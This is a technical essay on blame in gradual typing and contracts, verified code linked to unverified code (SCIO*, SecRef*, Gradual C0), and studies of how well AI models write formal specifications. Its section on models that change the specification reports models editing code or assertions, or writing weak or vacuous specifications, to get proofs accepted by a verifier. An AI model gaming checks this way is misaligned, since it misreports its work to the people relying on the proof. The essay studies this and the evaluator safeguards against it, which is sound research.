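Hybrid types, which Cormac Flanagan introduced in 2006, use a theorem prover to decide whether a value will always satisfy the type required of it. The prover returns true, false or maybe. If it returns true, no check is necessary. If it returns false, the compiler rejects the program. If it returns maybe, the compiler inserts a cast that checks the value at run time. Wadler and Findler describe their own calculus as the extreme case in which the prover always returns maybe.

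In verified code, the opposite extreme, a person or model has proved every condition inside the component, so every internal check would succeed and the internal casts can be removed. A specification such as the one for `charge` translates directly into a function type between subset types. The proof covers the inside of the component, and the blame theorem covers its boundary.

The theorem can be carried over to verified code as follows. If a component starts with all its casts in place, including those like `q`, and a proof shows that the internal casts always succeed, removing them doesn't change what the program does. Only the boundary casts can then fail, and they cannot blame the component where it has the more precise type.

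Zalewski and colleagues' relation for expressions with variables is close to what a verifier has to prove about the fee. For every price in `N` and every rule in `N → N`, if `rule(price) + 2` returns a value, that value is at least 0. A rule that ran forever would also satisfy the relation, so a verifier that also proves termination, as Dafny does, proves more than the theorem needs.

This remains an inference, since neither paper proves a theorem about components whose internal casts were removed after a proof made them unnecessary. Zalewski and colleagues leave checking conditions at compile time to future work. The argument looks sound to the extent that the proof and the boundary cast use the same specification and the same model of how programs run. Both assumptions need checking when a component is verified in a proof assistant but runs in a different language.

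Partial proof also helps. In an earlier version of their paper, Wadler and Findler pointed out that types with conditions give useful guarantees even without a theorem prover. If a model writes a function with a precise type and proves all but one of its conditions, the remaining cast marks where in the function blame can still arise. Wadler hopes for a language that ranges from dynamic types to full dependent types and falls back on run-time checks where proof is too hard. Much of the code that models write would fall in the middle of that range.

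### Specifications the calculus cannot express

The condition in a subset type must be ordinary program code that returns true or false, because a cast has to run it. Specifications in a proof assistant don't have this restriction. The calculus can handle the requirement on the pricing rule only because a cast to `N → N`, like a contract, checks the rule one call at a time. It has no type for the requirement that a more expensive item never cost less than a cheaper one, which compares every call with every other call. If a condition never finishes running, the program hangs and produces no blame label.

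In the 2009 calculus, conditions apply only to base types such as integers and booleans, so it can't express a specification of a whole function, such as "this function returns at least 0 when given 0". Greenberg and Benjamin Pierce found an example that shows why allowing such conditions isn't simple. The type `Pos → Pos` is a positive subtype of `N → N`, and functions of type `N → N` satisfy the condition above. Functions of type `Pos → Pos` do not, because calling one with 0 produces blame. Subtyping would no longer be transitive, and proofs about it rely on transitivity. Zalewski and colleagues avoid this by requiring only that the condition never return false, so a test that ends in blame does not count against the function. This lets their calculus attach conditions to any type.

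For verified code, the most serious gap in the theorem's proof is that it omits dependent function types, the counterpart of dependent contracts and the kind of specification that verified code uses most. Stating the zlib theorem as a type would require one, because the theorem relates the output to the input. Zalewski and colleagues add these types. They also object that the original relations ignore other variables that a condition might mention, but this matters mainly for dependent types, because Wadler and Findler explicitly ban such conditions.

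### Precision is not correctness

The calculus does not connect the precision of a type to the quality of the code. Untyped code can be free of bugs, in which case its casts never fail, and code with a precise type can compute the wrong answer within that type. For example, a version of `charge` that always returned 0 would have the type `(N, N → N) → N`, and the cast at its boundary would never blame it.

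A verified component can be on the less precise side. Suppose a model writes an unverified receipts module that declares the result of `charge` to be at least 1. The module's type for `charge` is more precise than the verified function's, because it restricts the result more. When a customer takes a free item, `charge` correctly returns 0, the cast from `N` to `Pos` fails, and the label names the verified function. This is consistent with the theorem, because the blame falls on the less precise side. The theorem protects a verified component only at boundaries where its proven type is at least as precise as the type on the other side.

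Sometimes neither type is more precise than the other. If a verified function takes an `N` and returns an `Int`, and its caller treats it as taking an `Int` and returning an `N`, the cast can blame the caller for passing −3 or the function for returning −3. The positive and negative relations still describe each half of the cast, but the slogan doesn't apply to the cast as a whole.

*How to Evaluate Blame for Gradual Types* (Lazarek, Greenman and colleagues, 2021) objects to the slogan's wording and, in a footnote, replaces "programs" with "components", since a program has many components and blame helps to find the faulty one. The correction matters for mixed code because a program that contains a failed cast has gone wrong somewhere, however well-typed most of it is. The paper also notes that a failed check points to the untyped module only for a programmer who trusts the type at the boundary.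 The opening heading of *How to Evaluate Blame for Gradual Types, Part 2* (Lazarek, Greenman and colleagues, 2023) is that gradual types "can be and often are wrong". Case D is an example of this, with a condition in place of an ordinary type.

Finally, components in the calculus interact only by passing values through casts. A program can return a value, end in blame or run forever, and it has no shared memory, files or network. Zalewski and colleagues' calculus has no mutable memory either. A real pricing rule might run in the same process as `charge` and, through a stray pointer, overwrite the price after the check had passed. The proof of `charge` would then not cover the new price, and no cast would have failed. The theorem applies to such a program only if something else stops unverified code from reaching the verified component's data except through the boundary.

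## Linking verified components to unverified code

Verified programs nearly always call unverified code, such as a file or network library. Developers usually write a specification for the outside code, prove the program correct on the assumption that this specification holds, and then link the two. Nothing enforces the assumption. *Securing Verified IO Programs Against Unverified Code in F\** (Andrici, Ciobâcă and colleagues, 2023) points out that the compilers for Rocq, Dafny and F\* (a programming language with a built-in verifier) work this way. They erase specifications when they produce executable code, and even the compilers with correctness proofs do so. If the shop compiled `charge` this way, a caller could pass −3 and no check would reject it.

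### Assumed specifications in Dafny and Verus

In Dafny, a programmer marks outside code with the attribute `{:extern}` and writes its specification next to it. If the pricing rule were a C# function, the declaration would look like this:

```
method {:extern} Rule(x: int) returns (y: int)
  requires x >= 0
  ensures  y >= 0
```

Dafny proves at each call that `x` is at least 0, then assumes that `y` is at least 0. If the C# code were the bad discount rule from case A, any proof that relies on the `ensures` line would not hold for the running program.

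Verus, the verifier for Rust, has similar markers. With `external_body`, Verus accepts a function's specification without examining its body. With `assume_specification`, a programmer attaches a trusted specification to an existing function, such as one in Rust's standard library. In both languages, reviewers can find the assumptions by searching for the markers. This matters because a single contradictory assumption can let the verifier prove anything.

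Programmers can test some of these assumptions at run time. *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (2023) notes that Dafny normally leaves specifications out of the compiled program, so they add no run-time overhead. An option restores checks at calls to external code, but only for clauses that Dafny can compile, such as `y >= 0`. Dafny can't compile a clause about every integer, because the test would never finish, or a clause about ghost variables, which exist only for the proof. Verus also erases specifications, so programmers have to write any tests by hand, for example in a small wrapper that returns the result only if the test passes.

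Some proofs need no assumptions about outside code. *Deductive Verification of Smart Contracts with Dafny* (2022) applies Dafny to programs on the Ethereum blockchain, which often call programs that other people wrote. The proofs allow for failures and any number of external calls, without requiring the code behind those calls. This approach suits properties of a program's own data, but `charge` returns whatever the rule returns, so its proof needs either an assumption about the rule or a check.

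### Checks in place of assumptions

Andrici and colleagues built SCIO*, a framework that converts such assumptions into run-time checks and comes with a machine-checked proof that the checks are enough. It covers F* programs that read and write files and network connections.

Their main example is a small web server. For each request, the server calls a handler, a function that somebody else supplies. The theorem about the server is that every request gets a response, and it depends on the handler, because the server leaves the replying to it. The handler receives the connection to the client, the request, and a function called `send` that it must use to reply. The server's interface includes these conditions:

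| Condition | Who must ensure it | How SCIO* enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| The request is valid and nobody has answered it yet | Server | Proof, no check |
| The handler passes `send` a valid response, and only one per request | Handler | Check when the handler calls `send` |
| `send` writes that response to the client | Server | Proof, no check |
| The handler has replied, or it reports an error | Handler | Check when the handler returns |
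| The handler opens files only in one folder, reads and closes only those files, and does no other input or output of its own | Handler | Check before each operation |

An ordinary compiler would drop all of these conditions. A handler that reported success at once, without replying, would then make the theorem false, although the server's proof contains no mistake. With SCIO*, a request goes as follows:

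1. The server calls the handler through a wrapper, which notes which connections have received a reply so far.
2. The handler calls `send`, which also has a wrapper. This wrapper tests whether the response is valid and whether one has already gone out. If either test fails, `send` does not run and the handler gets an error value.
3. The handler returns. Its wrapper tests whether the client has received a reply since step 1. If not, the wrapper replaces the handler's result with an error called `Contract_failure`.
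4. If the server receives an error, it sends the client an error response itself, so the request still gets a reply.

These wrappers are higher-order contracts of the kind Findler and Felleisen introduced, but they can't enforce the last condition in the table. If a handler reads a password file and sends the contents over the network, a check on return runs too late to stop it. SCIO* adds a monitor that tests each file and network operation against a policy before the operation runs. The handler can't bypass the monitor because it can only reach these operations through an argument it receives. Andrici and colleagues wrote one handler that tried to open `/etc/passwd`, one that tried to write to the client without `send`, and one that tried to open a network socket. The monitor refused all three operations.

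Some checks depend on earlier operations, but a complete history would grow without limit, so the programmer chooses a smaller record and proves that it represents the history faithfully. For the web server, the record contains the files the handler has opened, the connections that have received data, and whether the current request has been answered.

The programmer may also have to supply the checks, and F* accepts a check only with a proof that passing it implies the condition it stands for. For the handler, F* found three of the four proofs automatically. Some assumptions have no check that is both precise and quick to run, so choosing what to assume about outside code is also a design decision.

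### Checks the proof makes unnecessary

SCIO* adds no check when the server passes a request to the handler or when `send` returns. The monitor records the server's own file and network operations but doesn't test them against the policy. The blame theorem suggests leaving out the same call and return checks, but SCIO*'s proof goes further by covering a component with a machine-checked specification and real input and output.

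In the shop, the wrappers around `charge` would look roughly like this:

```
safe_rule(x)               =  y = rule(x)
                              if y ≥ 0 then y else Contract_failure

safe_charge(price, rule)   =  if price ≥ 0
                              then charge(price, safe_rule)
                              else Contract_failure
```

Neither wrapper checks the number that `charge` passes to the rule or the final result of `charge`. The shop also has to change `charge` to handle an error from the rule, because a failed check in SCIO* returns an error instead of stopping the program. The proof of `charge` must cover this case, and the new postcondition would be that the result is either an error or at least 0.

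### The security theorems

Let `P` be a verified program and `U` an unverified component that fits its interface. The first theorem concerns programs that start in verified code:

```
for every P and every U:
    behaviour of (compiled P linked with U)   satisfies   the postcondition of P
```

The proof is short because expanding the definitions shows that the linked program is `P` applied to a wrapped version of `U`. The wrappers and the monitor guarantee that the wrapped `U` meets the specification `P` assumes, so the original proof of `P` applies. For the web server, this means that every request gets a response no matter who wrote the handler.

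If the unverified code starts the program and uses the verified component as a library, as the shop does with `charge`, the theorem is weaker. It guarantees only that the program's input and output follow the specification of the monitor's policy, because a proof about a library cannot establish what the rest of the program will do with it.

The second theorem compares the compiled program with the original one:

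```
for every U there is a component S that meets the full specification,
such that for every P:
    behaviour of (compiled P linked with U)  =  behaviour of (P linked with S)
```

Because `S` depends on `U` but not on `P`, the unverified component can't do anything to the compiled program that a component obeying the specification couldn't have done to the original. This guarantee is called robust relational hyperproperty preservation. It also covers properties that compare several runs or several programs, such as whether an attacker can learn a secret by watching outputs.

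The theorem's one concession is that unverified code can see whether a check failed, which can reveal something about the verified program's data. Andrici and colleagues accept this because the server would otherwise have to crash whenever a handler misbehaved. They give `S` access to the same checks so that the two sides of the equation still match.

Both theorems require the unverified component to be F* code, although it needs no specification or proof. They also require that every program terminates and that the two sides share no memory that either can change. Andrici and colleagues translated the web server to OCaml to run it, and it served files to an ordinary browser, but the proofs do not cover this translation. Verifying the handler as well would remove the need for checks. In 2023 they considered that too much effort for most libraries, but this judgement is becoming less certain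 as models write more of the proofs.

### Private and shareable memory

SCIO* has no shared memory, so it can't describe a pricing rule that keeps a reference to the shop's data and overwrites the price after the check. A reference is a handle to a place in memory whose contents can change. *SecRef* (Andrici, Ahman and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to programs that pass references to unverified code.

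Their first example shows why this is difficult. A program stores 42 in one reference, `secret`, and passes a library another reference, `r`, which itself points to a third reference. The library keeps `r` and returns a function. The program then makes `r` point to a new reference and calls the function. Although the program passed only `r`, the library can now change three references: `r` itself, the one it pointed to at first, and the new one. To prove that `secret` still contains 42, the verifier has to determine which references the call could have changed. If it can't, it must assume the call could have changed all of them, and nearly every proof about memory fails.

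SecRef* solves this with labels on references. Every new reference starts out private, and the programmer can permanently relabel it as shareable. F* then proves that only shareable references cross to the unverified side, and that a shareable reference never points to a private one. This second rule is an invariant on all of memory, so unverified code cannot follow references from shared data to private data. In the example, F* rejects the program unless the programmer labels the new reference as shareable before making `r` point to it.

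A call into unverified code can then change shareable references but not private ones, whatever the code does. The labels exist only in the proof and disappear when the program compiles, so protecting private memory adds no run-time overhead.

A third label, encapsulated, is for references that unverified code can change only indirectly, by calling a verified function. One example is the call counter in a random-number generator. Unverified code can call the generator any number of times, but the counter can only go up. SecRef* adds no run-time checks in this example, because the generator requires nothing from its caller.

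### The autograder

The main example in Andrici and colleagues' SecRef* paper is a homework autograder. It takes a list of test numbers, a student's sorting function, and a private reference for the grade. The grade starts empty, and once set it can't change. The autograder builds a linked list from the numbers, labels it shareable, runs the student's function on it, and stores a grade.

The specification of the student's function has three parts, and SecRef* handles each differently:

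- The autograder must pass a shareable list. F* proves this before the program runs.
- The function may change only shareable references. This is true of all unverified code in SecRef*, so it needs neither a separate proof nor a check.
- If the function reports success, the list must be sorted, contain no loops and have the same values as before. The function's author proved nothing about this, so SecRef* checks it at run time.

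To confirm that the values are the same, the contract has to save the list's values before the call and compare them with the result afterwards. Without this check, a student could pass by returning an empty list, which is always sorted.

F* proves that the grade stays private while the student's function runs and that the autograder sets the grade. It does not prove that the grade is correct.

The two security theorems also hold for SecRef*, again with machine-checked proofs. In a larger test, Andrici and colleagues verified a scheduler that shares processing time fairly among unverified threads.

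The framework assumes that unverified code can't forge references, which is true in memory-safe languages such as OCaml but not in C, where a program can compute an address and write to it. The unverified code must again be in a subset of F*, must terminate, and can have no side effects except on memory. References can't store functions that have side effects, although real programs often store them. The trusted base includes F*'s type system, and the proofs do not cover the translation to OCaml.

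For C code, Agten, Jacobs and Piessens proposed a different defense in 2015. As Andrici and colleagues describe it, the program computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the memory that a call isn't supposed to touch, then computes it again when the call returns and compares the two. This catches stray writes through forged pointers, but the hashing adds work to every call. SecRef* avoids that work by requiring a memory-safe language.

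### What a failed check reports

Neither SCIO* nor SecRef* attaches a blame label to a failed check. In SCIO*, a handler that doesn't reply, passes `send` an invalid response, or tries to open a forbidden file causes a `Contract_failure`. SecRef* also returns an error that doesn't name a party.

When one verified component is linked to one unverified component, the missing label makes little difference. Both frameworks check only what the unverified component must ensure, so a failure can be blamed on that component, except in case C, where the machine doesn't run the code that was verified.

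Real programs have many unverified components, but both frameworks' theorems treat everything outside the verified program as a single party. In the shop, `safe_charge` returns the same error for the bad discount rule in case A as for the negative price in case B, even if different models wrote the two pieces of code. Labels could identify the module that supplied the value.

A general error can also mislead the person using the browser. When a handler fails, the web server returns HTTP status code 400 ("bad request"), which by convention means the client made the mistake, even though the fault was in the handler.

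SCIO* already collects some of the necessary information. Its monitor marks each operation with the side that performed it, so the policy can let the server write to a client but forbid the handler from doing so. However, the monitor doesn't record operations it refuses, so the history would not show the attempt on `/etc/passwd`.

Adding labels looks feasible, because each wrapper guards a known boundary. The program wouldn't have to stop when a check fails, as it does by default in Racket, since the wrapper could log the label and still return an error. Logging the details is also safer than putting them in the error value, which the unverified code can read. This is a suggestion for combining the two lines of work, and nobody has proved that such labels would satisfy blame correctness in these frameworks.

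### Gradual verification

SCIO* and SecRef* separate fully verified components from unverified ones. Gradual verification, which Bader, Aldrich and Tanter proposed in 2018, allows partial specifications, so some conditions in a function are proved and others are checked at run time. The idea comes from gradual typing. A programmer writes `?` for the missing part of a specification, either alone or next to known conditions.

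When the verifier reaches a condition it can't prove, it checks whether `?` could stand for a fact that would complete the proof. *Gradual Exact Logic* (2024) formalizes this by accepting code with the precondition "`?` and `P`" if an ordinary proof would succeed with some precondition stronger than `P`. The stronger precondition can't be a contradiction, or every program would pass. The verifier then inserts a run-time check for whatever it assumed.

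DiVincenzo, McCormack and colleagues (2022), in *Gradual C0*, built the first practicable tool of this kind for programs with linked data structures. It works on C0, a safe subset of C for teaching. C0 programs in this tool can't pass functions as arguments, so a version of `charge` for it would take only a price. Suppose a model writes the calling code and nobody has specified it:

```
int checkout(int subtotal, int coupon)
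//@ requires ?;
{
  return charge(subtotal - coupon);
}
```

The verifier can neither prove nor disprove that `subtotal - coupon` is at least 0, so the tool inserts `assert(subtotal - coupon >= 0)` before the call. If the code called `charge(-3)` instead, no assumption could make the argument nonnegative, and the verifier would reject the program before it ran. If a programmer later replaced `?` with `subtotal >= coupon`, the verifier could prove the condition and omit the check.

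The benefit is greater for data structures. DiVincenzo and colleagues give the example of a function that adds a node to the end of a linked list without creating a cycle. A full proof takes 27 lines of auxiliary specification, such as loop invariants and lemmas, for 18 lines of program and intended specification. With Gradual C0, a programmer can write only the precondition and postcondition and put `?` in the loop invariant. The tool proves some conditions, such as that the resulting list isn't empty, and checks the others at run time. Adding the specifications for memory safety removes the checks inside the loop. The programmer can stop there and leave the check for cycles to run time.

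Some of these checks need more than a simple comparison. To check memory safety, the program has to keep a table of which parts of memory each function may use. A condition on a whole list becomes a function that walks through the list.

Gradual C0 also comes with the gradual guarantee, which means that making a correct specification less precise never causes an error, either in the verifier or at run time. A team can therefore remove a half-finished specification without breaking a working program.

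Proofs about the tool have exposed mistakes in it. An early version removed run-time checks based on facts that could be out of date after certain calls. The work behind *Sound Gradual Verification with Symbolic Execution* (2023) uncovered the problem and led to the fix the tool now uses. DiVincenzo and colleagues observe that an earlier design, which checked everything at run time, did not need this fix. Because the risk comes from removing checks, a proof that the removal is safe is especially valuable. *Expanding Specification Capabilities of a Gradual Verifier with Pure Functions* (2025) added pure functions to the tool because some methods were impossible to specify without them. These functions have no side effects and make specifications easier to write. *Gradually Verifying Unfolding Expressions & Pure Functions* (2026) extends the soundness proof to them.

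### Measured overhead

For each of four data structures, DiVincenzo and colleagues started with a complete specification and sampled thousands of partial versions, from nothing but `?` to the full proof. They compared the running times with that of a version of the program that checked every specification at run time. The table gives the results for the largest workload.

| Data structure | Partial specifications | Average change in time | Worst case |
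|---|---|---|---|
| AVL tree (a self-balancing search tree) | 3,057 | −11.5% | +384.7% |
| Binary search tree | 3,473 | −21.7% | +436.1% |
| Sorted linked list | 1,745 | −20.7% | +603.3% |
| Composite tree (each node stores its subtree's size) | 2,577 | −30.1% | +419.0% |

Across all workloads, Gradual C0's average saving over full run-time checking was between 11.5% and 34.4%. DiVincenzo and colleagues did not try to optimize the fully checked version. They attribute the worst cases, which occurred when less than 20% of the specification was in place, to measurement error and to the tool's own bookkeeping, which they had not optimized either.

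As a program's specification grows, its running time first rises, because each new condition adds something to check at run time. It falls once the verifier has enough information to prove conditions, rises again at around 90% of the full specification, and drops to that of the original program when the proof is complete. The second rise comes from calls between functions with precise specifications and functions that still need checks, because the program must determine which memory to hand over at each call.

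Conditions on whole data structures, such as "this list has no loops", caused 67.6% of the largest slowdowns. DiVincenzo and colleagues recommend fully verifying the code that runs most often, in chunks large enough to need no checks inside, and placing the boundaries with unverified code where calls are rare. The advice also makes sense for a verified component among model-written code. However, they tested only small programs, and for each program they tested at most a few thousand of more than 2^100 possible specifications.

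### Blame in gradual verification

A failed check in Gradual C0 is a failed assertion with no blame label. The tool records which statement a check belongs to, so Meyer's rule could be used to add a label, but that label can be a poor one when specifications are partial.

Suppose a model writes a function `subtotal()` with the postcondition `?`, and a second function, `checkout`, that passes its result to `charge`. The verifier assumes that `subtotal()` returns at least 0 and inserts a runtime check of that assumption just before the call to `charge`. If `subtotal()` returns −3, the check fails inside `checkout`, and Meyer's rule assigns the blame to `checkout`. But the verifier accepted `checkout` only because the `?` on `subtotal()` allowed the assumption, so a more useful label would also name `subtotal()`. To produce that label, the tool would have to record which `?` allowed each assumption.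 In the blame calculus, a cast on the result of `subtotal()` would carry that information, but extending the blame theorem to specifications with `?` would need a new proof.

DiVincenzo and colleagues also ran into a version of case D while developing their AVL tree. They had fully specified and proved a helper function, `rotateRight`, but had left the specification of `insert`, which calls it, as `?`. When they ran the program, the precondition of `rotateRight` failed. The precondition was too narrow, and they corrected it. Under Meyer's rule, the blame would have fallen wrongly on `insert`, the less precisely specified function. Without the run-time check, they would have found the problem only deep into the proof of `insert`, a complicated 50-line function, and would have had to redo much of the work that relied on the wrong specification.

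## Contracts that are wrong, weak or missing

A run-time check compares a value with a contract but does not check the contract itself, so a mistake in the contract looks like a mistake in the value. In case D, −5 is a correct refund, but the check on the rule fails and blames `shop`, exactly as in case A. At this point the contract system has only the number −5, the condition "at least 0" and two labels. The contract does not include the returned goods that make −5 correct.

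Deleting the condition would let the refund through, but it would also let through the bad discount from case A, which produces the same −5. A better contract needs a fact that the old one left out. Suppose `charge` also receives `credit`, the value of the goods the customer has returned:

```
requires:  rule(x) ≥ −credit   for every x ≥ 0
ensures:   the result ≥ −credit
```

In case D the credit is 10, so −5 passes. In case A it is 0, so −5 fails and the label again names a component with a real bug. The proof of `charge` still takes one step. But nobody could work out this contract from the failed call, because writing it requires knowing that the shop accepts returns.

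### "Assuming the contract is correct"

Findler added the words "assuming the contract is correct" to Racket's error messages in July 2014 to acknowledge this limit. Tobin-Hochstadt (2014), in *Push #29023*, objected that Racket could just as well add "assuming there isn't a compiler bug". In this view, most programmers run into contracts that somebody else wrote, such as those in the standard library, and can't change them, so the caveat only makes a long message longer.

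Findler replied that users don't write the compiler but do write the contract. Tobin-Hochstadt then argued that the caveat suits contracts that state strong guarantees for complex public components, while most Racket contracts are simple checks on small private functions. Felleisen thought it was impossible to distinguish the two kinds and proposed trying the new wording for a while, and the wording was still there in 2021.

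Both caveats apply to the shop, since a compiler bug produces case C and a bad contract produces case D. The caveat about contracts matters more when models write much of the code, because the person reading the error message may not have written the component or its contract.

### Where the blame lands

Case D is only one way for a contract to go wrong. The label depends on the defect:

| Defect | Example in the shop | Label |
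|---|---|---|
| The contract demands too much of a result | The rule may not return −5 for a refund | The rule's supplier, which did nothing wrong |
| The precondition excludes valid inputs | The price must be greater than 0, but the shop gives away samples | The caller |
| The contract demands too little | The rule returns 50 for an item priced at 5, which is at least 0 | None |
| There is no contract | The −5 from case A goes into the day's takings | None, and the error turns up in the accounts |

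Verification protects against some of these defects better than others. If a component's contract guarantees more than its code delivers, the verifier rejects the proof. But a stricter requirement on the inputs or a weaker guarantee about the result makes a proof easier. The pricing rule is an input to `charge`, so banning negative results from the rule made the proof possible and put the blame on the unverified side.

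If a precondition is so strong that no input can meet it, a verifier accepts any code. A run-time check exposes this mistake on the first call by blaming the caller. It can't expose a postcondition so weak that every result satisfies it, because that check never fails.

A precondition can look reasonable but be too narrow. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that searches a sorted list. One specification requires each number to be larger than the one before it. The list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 is sorted, but a contract with this precondition would blame the caller that passed it.

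Slides titled *popl 2020 blame shifting talk* (2020) illustrate weak contracts with a module that should produce prime numbers but produces 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on. A contract that requires only positive integers accepts the 4 and assigns no blame, while one that requires primes rejects the 4 and blames the module.

When a boundary has no contract, blame can be assigned at the next boundary that has one. In the earlier Racket example, the file that defined the function was blamed for the 3 that another file had passed, because no contract guarded the boundary between the two files (Findler, 2021).

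A contract can also be impossible to satisfy. *Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame* (2023) formalizes contracts between two parties that act in step. In its logic, an impossible contract counts as violated although neither party caused the violation. Findler and Felleisen's rules instead blame whoever supplied the value, even if no value could meet the condition.

### How well models write specifications

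Richter and Wehrheim (2025), in *Beyond Postconditions*, tested whether models can write contracts from a Python function's name, parameters and documentation, without seeing its code. They call this task NL2Contract. Their standard for a sound contract has two parts. With `V` for the set of valid inputs and `f` for the correct function, they are:

```
for every x:        Pre(x)  implies  x is in V
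for every x in V:   Pre(x)  implies  Post(x, f(x))
```

If both lines hold, every violation of the postcondition is a real bug in the function, so a sound contract can't cause the wrong blame in case D. The contract can still be too narrow, since a precondition that accepts nothing satisfies both lines. Richter and Wehrheim therefore also measure completeness, which requires that every buggy version of the function violates the contract on some input.

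The study used 164 short programming problems and collected ten contracts per problem from each of three models, GPT-5 (Chat), GPT-4o and CodeQwen 2.5. A contract counted as sound if CrossHair, a tool that searches for inputs that break a contract, found no violation by the correct solution within 60 seconds. To estimate completeness, the study ran CrossHair on buggy versions of the solutions written by ChatGPT, with a median of 55 per problem. For comparison, the same models were also given an older prompt that asks only for postconditions.

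| Result (range over the three models) | Postcondition only | Full contract |
|---|---|---|
| Sound on the first attempt | 11.5–13.4% | 66.7–81.1% |
| Unsound because it accepts invalid inputs | 75.8–82.0% | 10.4–12.4% |
| Sound contracts that catch every buggy version | 2.8–4.8% | 12.9–29.9% |

The difference comes mostly from preconditions. One function returns the largest prime factor of a number, and its documentation says that the number is greater than 1 and not prime. Without that precondition, CrossHair reported the correct function as faulty for the input 1. A run-time check would make the same error, blaming the function for its caller's mistake.

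The last row shows that most of the sound contracts were too weak to catch every buggy version, although CrossHair may be responsible for some of the misses. The contracts were still useful. Of 31 real bugs from student-level programs, CrossHair could confirm 19 with human-written specifications, 14 with the models' full contracts, and 3 to 5 with postconditions alone.

One alarm concerned a reference solution assumed to be correct. The function approximates a square root to within a tolerance. The models treated this as requiring an error smaller than the tolerance, but the code guarantees only an error no larger than the tolerance. For the square root of 2 with a tolerance of 0.25, it returns 1.5, whose square, 2.25, is off by exactly 0.25. A contract based on the models' reading would blame the function, but the documentation may need correcting instead. Richter and Wehrheim leave that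 decision to the developer.

### Contracts that pass the verifier

When a model writes both a contract and the proof that the code meets it, the verifier checks only that the two fit together. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, measured how much this misses. They ran five models in four different workflows on 762 Rust functions, which gave 13,716 files containing a function, a generated contract and a proof. Verus accepted 7,081 usable ones, and Wang and colleagues checked these in three ways:

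- They tried to prove that the precondition rules out every input or that the postcondition permits every output.
- They tested the contract on inputs and outputs already known to be right or wrong.
- They tried to prove that the contract is equivalent to a reference contract.

Only 42.3% of the accepted files passed all three. In one example of a failure, a function should return the shortest list in a collection. The generated contract requires the result to have the right length but not to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], it would accept [9].

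The remaining 57.7% were not all wrong. More than half of the flagged files were flagged only because Verus failed to prove an implication, which can happen even when the implication is true. Wang and colleagues had firmer evidence of a problem in about a quarter of all accepted files, either a concrete counterexample or a proof that the contract was empty. Empty contracts were rare, at 104 files, unlike the programs without postconditions that Vempaty and colleagues collected.

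Some reference contracts also seemed too weak, since many generated contracts were provably at least as strong as their references. Wang and colleagues sent 61 suspicious references to experts, who found likely defects in 36. In one case, 11 accepted contracts from five models all required the minimum of a list to be one of its elements, but the reference did not. Adding that requirement made the reference equivalent to 10 of the 11.

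The models in that study, which include GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, are far behind the best models of late 2026. Results for newer models depend heavily on how researchers judge a specification:

- **By running it.** Agarwal and colleagues made Verus specifications executable and tested them on 581 competitive programming problems. Their tests included inputs that competitors had designed to break each other's solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 77.8% of the problems, and the other leading models on 51.1% to 57.8%. Some models failed to specify problems that they could solve in code.
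- **By proving it on examples.** Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, required proofs in Rocq that a specification accepts hundreds of correct results per problem, and tried to prove that it also accepts wrong ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 28.05%. But when the same model had to prove the correct results for specifications written by people, it finished only 30.49% of the problems. The low score therefore mostly reflects the difficulty of the proofs.
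- **By comparing it with a reference.** Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, gave CLEVER, a set of 161 problems in Lean, to three coding agents. The agents wrote arguably valid specifications for 87.0% to 98.8% of the problems, but proved at most 41.6% equivalent to the reference.

Sosso and colleagues attribute most of that last gap to errors in the benchmark. They found arguably wrong references for 80 of the 161 problems, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. Another 13 problems had descriptions that could reasonably be read in more than one way. The 98.8% depends partly on the agents' own judgement, which Sosso and colleagues inspected, and the problems are short. Given good descriptions of small functions, the best models write specifications about as well as the people who wrote these references. The shop's problem is harder because its description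 may leave out refunds.

### Models that change the specification

A model that has to get a proof accepted can change the statement instead of proving it. In *LiveFMBench*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models 630 C programs, each with an assertion to prove. The models had to add whatever annotations the verifier needed without changing the code or the assertion. Depending on the model and the set of programs, between 8.7% and 72.8% of the answers changed the code or the assertion. Excluding these answers lowered measured success by about 20%.

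Many of the changes were harmless. In one, the original assertion required every element of an array to be 0, but the model's version allowed 1s at positions above about 16 million. The array had fewer than 100,000 elements, so the exception never applied. The verifier had still accepted an assertion that differed from the original, and its verdict did not show the difference.

Training can encourage this behaviour. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lists weak or vacuous specifications among the ways a model can pass a verifier without doing the task.

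Changing a specification can also move the blame. Suppose the discount rule from case A has its own module, `discount`, and a model has to prove that the rule's results are at least 0. It can't, since the rule returns −5 for a price of 5. If the model adds the precondition that the price is at least 10, the proof succeeds. Now when `charge` calls the rule with 5, the new precondition fails, and the blame label is `shop`, which imported the rule and passed it on. Under the original contract, the label was `discount`. The new label is correct for the new contract, but someone who asked for a rule that works at every price would want the label to be `discount`.

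Evaluators fix the specification in advance to stop models from changing it. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), a check recovers the specification from the finished program and compares it with the one the model received, which catches every clause that the model weakened, strengthened, dropped or added. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026) describes a stricter setup, in which an external verifier replays each submission in a clean environment against a specification that the agents can't edit, and rejects proofs that rely on unapproved axioms. These measures don't correct mistakes in the original specification. The quantum project relies on its researchers to audit the specification and revise it when they find a loophole.

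### Contracts around a live model call

Some programs call a model while they run and act on its answer. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the contracts at these call sites in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*. The study is relevant to contracts that are missing or too weak, but its percentages don't carry over to boundaries between ordinary modules, because the unverified party is the model itself, not code that a model wrote earlier, and it can give a different answer each time.

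Weng and colleagues examined 496 call sites in 40 popular open-source agent systems, which together contain 13.4 million lines of code. Reading the code shows which checks exist but not which ones should exist, so they used AI agents that each had different information. One agent described what each call has to achieve. Another derived the necessary constraints from that description without seeing the code, a third extracted the constraints that the code enforces, and a fourth compared the two lists. Human reviewers checked the agents' work, making 17,428 judgements.

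Of 2,699 expected constraints, 63% were not fully met. For 39% of all constraints, the check covered only some values or paths. Another 15% had no counterpart in the code, and the remaining unmet constraints had a check that came too late, was too weak or allowed what the constraint forbids. Although 82% of the call sites had checks both before and after the call, only 5.3% met their whole expected contract.

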